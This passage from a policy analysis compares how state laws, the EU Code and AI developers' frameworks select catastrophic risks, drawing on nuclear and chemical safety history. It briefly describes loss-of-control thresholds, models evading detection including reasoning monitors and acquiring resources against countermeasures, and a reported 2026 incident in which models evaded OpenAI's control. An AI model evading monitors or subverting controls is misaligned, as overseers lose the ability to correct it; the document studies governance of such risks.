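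New York adopted the same definition. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, notes that most state AI laws deal instead with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, so other laws may address some of the harms this definition excludes.

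### Exemptions that work as selection tests

Both states exempt information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This is a novelty test that applies only to the information a model provides. A textbook account of how a pathogen spreads is exempt, but an explanation of why a novice's experiment failed, worked out from the novice's description, probably isn't, because no textbook would give the novice that answer. OpenAI's test is broader because it also covers scale, cost and who could cause the harm.

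If someone asks a model for dangerous instructions and posts the answer on a public forum, a developer could use the exemption to argue that its own model may repeat the instructions, because the forum is a source other than a foundation model. If courts accepted this argument, each leak would widen the exemption.

The definition also exempts lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful federal military operation that relied on a model would fall outside it even if it killed thousands. This exemption depends on who acts, and neither OpenAI nor Meta publishes anything like it.

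The states also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This causation test is close to the "material factor" standard that Meta adopted in April 2026, and Meta may have taken that wording from the law.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. If a cyberattack cost a company $400 million in repairs and its shares lost $5 billion in value, only the $400 million would count, which is below the threshold.

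| Test | OpenAI and Meta | European Code, for risks beyond the four named | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Required: a causal pathway | Required in looser form: actual or reasonably foreseeable effects, or wide reach | Required: "foreseeable and material" |
| Measurable | Required at OpenAI; no separate test at Meta | Absent from selection; applies to risk tiers afterwards | Absent |
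| Severe | Required | Required: significant impact on the EU market, with no figure | Required: more than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident |
| Net new | Required: compared with a world without advanced AI | Required in another form: specific to the most advanced models | Applies only to publicly available information |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Required: at least one of the two | Only counts | Absent, but the single-incident rule has a similar effect |
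| Spread across the value chain | Absent | Required | Absent |
| On a closed list of incidents | Absent | Absent | Required |

### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI meets its legal duties with the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers the four European risks, and keeps the Preparedness Framework, with its three Tracked Categories, for its own approach. The Frontier Governance Framework's entry on loss of control combines the two legal lists. It includes the failure to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model, from the Code, and the list of crimes from California's law. The framework's general definition of systemic risk mentions more than 50 deaths but not the serious injuries that California also counts.

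For cyberattack and biological weapons, the upper two of the three tiers closely follow the High and Critical thresholds. But for loss of control, OpenAI wrote tiers for abilities that it only studies under the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the second tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection across several evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At the third, it can acquire resources despite active countermeasures. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, but under its own criteria it had set no thresholds for such abilities. This is decent evidence that a legal duty can lead a company to write thresholds before it considers the science mature.

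The law has had less effect elsewhere. OpenAI covers nuclear weapons in this document but mentions them in none of its tiers, and it repeats its claim that nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting. The Code's list of methods includes "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which may answer that objection. OpenAI also gives no tiers for manipulation, although the Code requires them for every named risk. The public document is a summary, and the AI Office is entitled to the full version, which may contain more.

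The arrangement also affects how OpenAI can change each list. Its legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the company promises to publish material changes to it, with reasons, within 30 days. It makes no such promise for the Preparedness Framework, so if it removed cybersecurity from both documents, it would have to explain the removal only for the one meant for regulators.

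California's definition of a "frontier AI framework" may weaken this separation, because it covers a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the developer calls them. A regulator could argue that the Preparedness Framework fits this definition and that OpenAI must comply with it too. California also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, in any document.

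### How other developers handled the same duties

Anthropic had divided its documents in the same way five months earlier, on 19 December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with SB 53, and that the plans cover cyberattacks, biological threats, nuclear risks and loss of control. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic explains that it separates the documents to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face".

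That aim is reasonable, since a policy covering every legal duty would be long and might distract its authors from the main dangers. But the separation also lets a company decide how much work to do on a risk that only the law requires it to list.

Google DeepMind's main framework already covers all four European risks in some form, so it has less need for a second list. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, so it must show compliance with the AI Act another way and need not accept the Code's four named risks. In April 2026 it still adopted a yearly review and a requirement to justify changes, similar to those in the Code and California's law. California's definition includes nuclear weapons, which Meta's framework lists only as an emerging risk, though Meta may address them in other documents.

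### What a fixed list gains and costs

Without the European Code, OpenAI would probably not have returned to manipulation so soon after it stopped tracking persuasion. With a shared list, a company also gains no advantage over its rivals by dropping a risk, because the others have the same duty. The list also lets outsiders compare how several companies handle the same risk.

California's list could easily become outdated. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers every year, but it need not review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new oversight office may recommend updates to any part of the state's law in yearly reports starting in 2028. In both states, legislators would still have to pass any change.

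The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how badly a list can fit events. The models evaded OpenAI's control, one of California's three types of incident, but caused nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. With no deaths or injuries, OpenAI would have had to report a "critical safety incident" only if the models had used deception to subvert its controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either way about whether those conditions were met, even though the break-in was one of the clearest warnings of the year.

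The Code adapts more easily, because signatories must look for unlisted risks each time they carry out a full assessment. Its four named risks still need updating, and the experts who led the drafting recommended a review about every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. Two years may be too long, since OpenAI rated a model Critical for cybersecurity less than 17 months after publishing its threshold for that rating. Legislators can act faster. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act less than two years after the Act came into force, to simplify how governments and companies apply it.

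Companies can also comply without committing to much. Both states require a large developer to publish its thresholds for catastrophic risk but let it set them. New York's attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise little. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first penalty would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

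The Code combines a fixed minimum with a continuing search for other risks, which seems better than either a closed list or a company's own criteria. The minimum keeps companies from dropping risks they would rather not track, and the search can find risks that the drafters missed. The weakness is that each company decides which of the additional risks are systemic. But signatories must record the key decisions in their risk assessments and show the record to the AI Office on request, so regulators could ask why a company left a risk out.

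## How nuclear and chemical safety ruled accidents out, and what followed

Nuclear and chemical regulators had to decide which dangers to leave out long before AI companies did. Engineers can always imagine an accident that a plant could not survive, so regulators needed a rule for where to stop. For decades they stopped at the worst accident they considered "credible", but several accidents beyond that limit then happened.

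### The maximum credible accident

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated American reactors until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. In 1962 the AEC issued rules on where companies could build reactors. Its staff judged a site partly by the maximum credible accident, the worst one they thought could really happen. The NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions* (2025), a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, describes the calculation. Staff assumed that the core melted and instantly released all of its noble gases, half of its iodine and 1% of its solid material into the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. They also assumed that the containment would hold.

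That approach was cautious about damage to the core but optimistic that the containment building would hold. In 1966, experts reviewing larger reactors realised that a molten core might melt through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. An AEC task force acknowledged the next year that this could happen if the emergency cooling system failed. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by NRC historian Thomas Wellock (2021), reports that the task force wanted emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would not be credible, and that the AEC moved its safety research from molten cores to tests of the cooling system. An industry body argued that research into extreme accidents was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". Once officials had ruled the accident out, they had less reason to study it, much as an AI company has less reason to build tests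 for a risk it does not track.

American nuclear rules came to distinguish three groups of events. Some upsets will probably happen at least once in a plant's life, and the plant must get through them without fuel damage. Design-basis accidents are rarer, but engineers must still design the plant to withstand them and keep any release of radiation within set limits. Historically, few rules directly addressed severe accidents, in which several things fail and the core melts. Regulators mostly tried to make them unlikely.

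This approach made licensing manageable because engineers could analyse a short list of accidents, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, using pessimistic assumptions and without calculating how often each would occur. It relied on the idea that a plant able to survive the largest break would also survive smaller ones.

### Putting a number on "credible"

The AEC left the worst accidents, which it called Class 9, out of its environmental assessments because it judged their probability to be about one in 100 million, too low to be credible. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted more than judgement to support this. In 1973, White House environmental advisers told the AEC that if it considered these accidents incredible, it "should tell the world why".

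According to Wellock, the AEC's staff eventually adopted an informal goal of no more than one major accident in a million years of reactor operation, and no more than one in ten million years for any individual scenario, such as damage from a major tornado. The limit for each scenario was lower because the risks of several scenarios add up. Ten scenarios at that limit would reach the overall goal, and 100 would exceed it tenfold.

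The NRC later used explicit frequency bands in preliminary reviews of new reactor designs. Staff proposed these in 1989:

| Event category | Approximate frequency per plant | Use |
|---|---|---|
| I | Once in 100 years or more often | Treated as an upset to expect during the plant's life |
| II | Down to once in 10,000 years | Equivalent to design-basis accidents |
| III | Down to once in ten million years | Severe events that designers must also consider |
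| IV | Similar to the accidents used in existing emergency plans | Used to judge whether the area around the plant needs an emergency plan |

The limit for category II includes any accident that 100 reactors would probably have once in 100 years of operation, or 10,000 reactor-years. Staff suggested using one in 100,000 reactor-years instead, to allow for uncertainty. They set the limit for category III ten times below their target of one in a million years for large releases of radiation, because several accidents that were each rarer than the target might together exceed it.

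AI companies could apply the same reasoning to the whole industry. Ten developers over 20 years make 200 company-years, so a disaster with a one in 200 chance per company per year would happen about once on average, even though each company could truthfully call it unlikely.

But the probabilities were hard to check. To be 95% confident that an accident happens less than once in ten million reactor-years, regulators would need about 30 million reactor-years without such an accident. Estimates also varied depending on who made them. In a dispute over how likely a reactor was to fail to shut down when it should, the manufacturer General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called the company's figure "nonsense". The AEC could reject it because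 it had its own technical staff, whereas nobody outside OpenAI or Meta has to approve their judgement that a risk is implausible.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor, to estimate the probability of a major accident. His team of nearly 60 experts combined fault trees with event trees, which follow what might happen after something goes wrong. The method became known as probabilistic risk assessment.

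The AEC expected Rasmussen to confirm that each reactor had a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown per year. His 1974 draft put the chance at one in 17,000. With the 1,000 reactors that some people then expected the country to build, that would mean a meltdown about every 17 years instead of every 1,000. The main contributors to the risk were small leaks, human error, and single causes that disabled several systems at once. The dramatic accidents that regulators had concentrated on contributed less.

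Critics attacked the final 1975 version for incomplete data, flawed calculations and unsound comparisons with other risks, and the NRC partly rejected it in January 1979. Two months later, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania misunderstood what was happening during a small leak, and about half of the fuel melted. In theory, the accident should have been less severe than the large pipe break that the plant was designed to handle.

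An NRC inquiry led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin concluded that the design-basis method was no longer sufficient, because some important accidents fell outside it or got too little attention. Although some of its numbers were wrong, Rasmussen's study had correctly identified where to look for serious accidents. Its record is one of the better arguments for estimating probabilities even when the data are poor.

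The NRC soon required plants to control the hydrogen that damaged fuel gives off, and it stopped granting new operating licences without a satisfactory emergency plan. In October 1980 it said it was considering a general rule on accidents beyond the design basis. It withdrew the proposal in 1985 after concluding that existing plants posed no undue risk. From 1988 it instead asked operators to look for weaknesses particular to their own plants, and in 1991 it extended the request to cover earthquakes, fires and floods.

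The NRC had meanwhile stated how much risk it would accept. Under its 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. If five people in 10,000 die in accidents each year, reactor accidents may add an annual risk of five in ten million. OpenAI's standard for an acceptable release includes no comparable figure.

### Fukushima and the rules beyond the design basis

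On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck Japan, and a tsunami more than 14 metres high hit the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant. The plant's original design assumed a tsunami of about 3 metres, and its operator, TEPCO, had later raised the assumption to about 6. In 2008, TEPCO had calculated that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 metres, but managers doubted the assumptions used and asked for further research. The water knocked out most of the plant's power, and three reactor cores melted.

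TEPCO's own staff had described the scenario three years before the Fukushima accident, but managers left it out of the design while they waited for better evidence. An AI company takes a similar gamble when it keeps a risk on a research list because the threat model is immature. This may be reasonable, but the harm can occur before the research is finished.

In the United States, the NRC ordered every operating reactor in March 2012 to prepare for external events beyond its design basis. Operators had to show that they could keep the reactor core and the used fuel cool, and protect the containment, in three phases:

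1. At first, they rely on equipment already installed in the plant.
2. They then bring in portable equipment kept on the site.
3. Finally, they get enough outside equipment and supplies to continue indefinitely.

The industry also set up two national centres that store equipment ready to send to a damaged plant. By June 2018, all operating power reactors had complied with the order, and NRC inspectors had checked the arrangements.

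This approach does not depend on predicting the disaster. A portable pump is useful whether a flood, an earthquake or something nobody thought of has cut off the cooling. Meta's approach to loss of control similarly starts from the safeguards that would have to fail.

Some of these measures had been available much earlier. In a 1989 letter, the NRC encouraged operators of one type of boiling-water reactor to install stronger vents for relieving pressure in the containment. Most of the Fukushima reactors were of this type. After the accident, the NRC required reliable vents on these reactors and one related type, and then required the vents to work even after the core had been damaged. Every affected American plant had complied by June 2019.

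The NRC still regulates accidents beyond the design basis less strictly than those within it. Under its policy for newer water-cooled designs, equipment used only in severe accidents does not need the same backup systems or quality checks as equipment for design-basis accidents. In 2019 the commissioners decided not to require every plant's emergency strategy to cover updated earthquake estimates, and left the matter to be settled plant by plant. They had earlier declined to adopt a more comprehensive system for managing risk.

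### Worst cases in the chemical industry

American chemical rules handle unlikely accidents differently. Under a 1996 EPA programme, a company that holds large amounts of certain toxic or flammable substances must analyse a worst-case release. It assumes that the vessel or pipe whose failure would cause harm furthest away loses its entire contents. For a toxic gas, it assumes that the release lasts ten minutes in light wind and stable air, which keep the cloud concentrated. The company may take into account barriers that work without people or machinery, such as a wall around a tank, but not alarms, automatic valves or quick action by staff. It then calculates how far the harm would reach and how many people live within that distance.

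The company must also analyse alternative releases, which are more likely accidents, such as a split hose or an overfilled tank, that could still harm people outside the site. In this analysis it may take active safeguards into account. Suppose the worst case reaches 10 kilometres and the alternative 1 kilometre, in an area with 500 people per square kilometre. The worst case would threaten about 157,000 people and the alternative about 1,600. Emergency planners need both figures to know how bad an accident could be and how many people a more likely one would threaten.

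The company doesn't have to show that the worst case is likely or describe exactly how the vessel would fail, so nobody has to argue over whether it is credible. But this applies only to the substances the government chooses to cover, and the rules exempt petrol stored in distribution depots. The accident that most clearly exposed the weakness of judging which accidents are credible happened at a petrol depot in Britain.

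### Buncefield

Early on 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. The tank's gauge had stuck, and the system that should have stopped the flow did not work. The tank began to overflow at about 05:20. Petrol fell down its sides and broke into droplets, which evaporated into a cloud that spread beyond the site. The cloud exploded at 06:01. *Buncefield Investigation Board publishes Final Report*, by the law firm CMS, records 43 injuries. Nobody died, probably in part because the surrounding offices were nearly empty on a Sunday morning.

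The official inquiry, by the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, said planners had not considered such an explosion "sufficiently credible" when deciding how to use the land nearby. Safety planning was based on a fire in a pool of spilt liquid. Regulators and site operators had considered a vapour cloud where tankers were loaded, but judged it less dangerous to people outside the site than a large pool fire.

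The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, also relied on that assumption when it decided which nearby building projects to review. In 1983 it set the review distance at 250 metres from the site boundary. It reduced this to 190 metres in 1996 and 185 metres in 2001, after more detailed calculations that still modelled a pool fire.

The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board listed seven similar accidents from 1962 to 1999, four of them caused by overfilled storage tanks, though it cautioned that some might not be comparable because nearby obstacles could have made the explosions stronger. In the Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report*, its chairman, Lord Newton, admitted that it had at first accepted the common expert view that the Buncefield explosion was unprecedented. The Board soon learned of large petrol vapour clouds elsewhere. This knowledge had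 not reached the people who decided which accidents were credible.

Even after the explosion had destroyed much of the oil depot, experts struggled to fully explain why it was so violent. A method in use at the time predicted blast pressures of 20 to 50 millibars in the nearby car parks, but investigators estimated that the real pressures had been 700 to 1,000 millibars. The advisory group, whose work HSE published as *Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1 (Volumes 1 and 2)*, could not identify a single scenario that accounted for the severity.

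OpenAI and Meta both require a causal pathway before they track a risk. At Buncefield, people could have described the spill and the cloud in advance, but not the violence of the explosion that made the event so destructive. A record of similar accidents would have been a better reason to prepare than a complete explanation. HSE's *Review of vapour cloud explosion incidents* later found that a high proportion of large vapour cloud explosions occur in little or no wind, which gives a simple warning sign.

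CERN made the same mistake with its Large Hadron Collider, where a 2008 accident released helium in a way that engineers' scenarios had not covered. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) describes how CERN then redefined the maximum credible incident and increased the equipment's capacity to relieve pressure.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear regulators and AI companies both leave out dangers, but for different reasons and under different supervision.

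| | American reactors | OpenAI and Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for leaving a danger out | It is too infrequent | It fails one of the written tests, none of which sets a minimum likelihood |
| Evidence | Failure records, component tests and expert judgement | Threat models, evaluations of models and expert judgement |
| Who makes the decision | The operator supplies the analysis and the NRC reviews it | The company |
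| Duties for dangers left out | Some equipment, procedures and inspections | Research on some of them, with no fixed timetable |

The NRC's general design criteria for reactors, *10 CFR 50 App A*, allow a plant's design to exclude some effects of a burst pipe only if analyses "reviewed and approved by the Commission" show that a rupture is extremely unlikely. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to give a regulator its reasons for no longer tracking persuasion as a risk before the change took effect.

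The comparison is too favorable to nuclear regulation if it includes only the modern system. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted the industry it regulated, claimed that a major accident was extremely unlikely, based on a poll of experts. It kept an updated accident study from the public for years because the results were alarming. The modern system has better data partly because hundreds of reactors have run for decades and regulators have learned from accidents where their estimates were wrong.

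Nuclear rules for accidents beyond the design basis now require much more than OpenAI's Research Categories do. Both cover dangers that do not get full treatment, but reactor operators must have pumps, procedures and trained staff ready, while OpenAI mainly promises to keep studying the dangers. OpenAI's approach is closer to the NRC's between 1985 and 2011, when the agency ran a large research programme on severe accidents, required a few specific measures and left much of the rest to operators' own programmes. Even then, operators had to examine each plant and report what they found, a duty AI companies could adopt fairly easily.

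### Proposals to use these methods for AI

AI governance researchers generally like the nuclear precedent for domestic safety rules. The survey *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) calls work in this area "quite optimistic". Under "affirmative safety", one proposal the survey covers, a developer would have to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance, and a regulator would no longer have to prove that a model was dangerous.

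*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies the idea to a hypothetical project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Before passing each checkpoint, its technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The project's board would set acceptable levels of risk. The paper notes that the NRC expects a new reactor to have a large-scale meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Rasmussen's estimate of one in 17,000, which startled the AEC, would have met that limit. According to the paper, however, nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's.

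The case for stating an accident frequency is that it ties safeguards to an expected harm. AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that this makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate, because they no longer correspond directly to particular accidents. A company could estimate how much each safeguard reduces the chance of a disaster, and spend the most on the ones that reduce it most.

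The main objection is that analysts cannot foresee enough of the ways an AI model might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that classical probabilistic assessment assumes people can identify and specify most of a system's possible failures. Engineers can list the valves in a reactor, but nobody can list everything a language model might do for millions of users, and a model can make its errors hard to notice. Deliberate misuse adds a difficulty because attackers, unlike failing equipment, look for weaknesses that inspectors missed.

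*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) tries to meet this objection by having analysts start by working systematically through a model's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of the harms they find and combine the results in a risk report card. This should reduce the chance of overlooking a whole type of danger, though analysts still estimate many of the probabilities by judgement.

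AI companies could use both estimated probabilities and fixed scenarios, as nuclear regulators do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that regulators use probabilistic analysis to cover a wide range of accidents, from damage to the core to the effects on public health, and a deliberately limited set of scenarios to ensure a minimum of protection even if the probabilities are wrong. AI companies' tracked categories are something like the limited set, but the companies lack the wider analysis that might show whether they chose the right categories.

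Companies might also produce the numbers only to satisfy a rule, and a precise figure can easily hide a poor analysis, as General Electric's one in 400 trillion did. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI, argues that a superficial approach to managing risk contributed to the 2011 Fukushima disaster. It recommends rules that reward companies for engaging with new risks instead of following preset procedures.

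Suppose a company thinks criminals will attempt a particular kind of AI-assisted attack between once in ten years and ten times a year, and that between 0.1% and 10% of attempts will succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is then between 0.0001 and 1 a year. The upper figure is 10,000 times the lower one, and no calculation based on these figures could establish the true risk.

The company could still use these estimates to decide whether to leave the risk out. If it excluded a danger only when its highest reasonable estimate was below one in 10,000 a year, this attack would stay on the list unless better evidence brought the estimate below that level. Outsiders could also see which estimate they disagreed with. But almost every poorly understood risk would stay on the list too, and no company could give all of them full testing and safeguards. The NRC addressed this problem after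 2011 by setting lighter duties for dangers beyond the design basis. For AI, those duties might include a basic test of every new model, a plan for withdrawing it quickly, and a person responsible for carrying out that plan.
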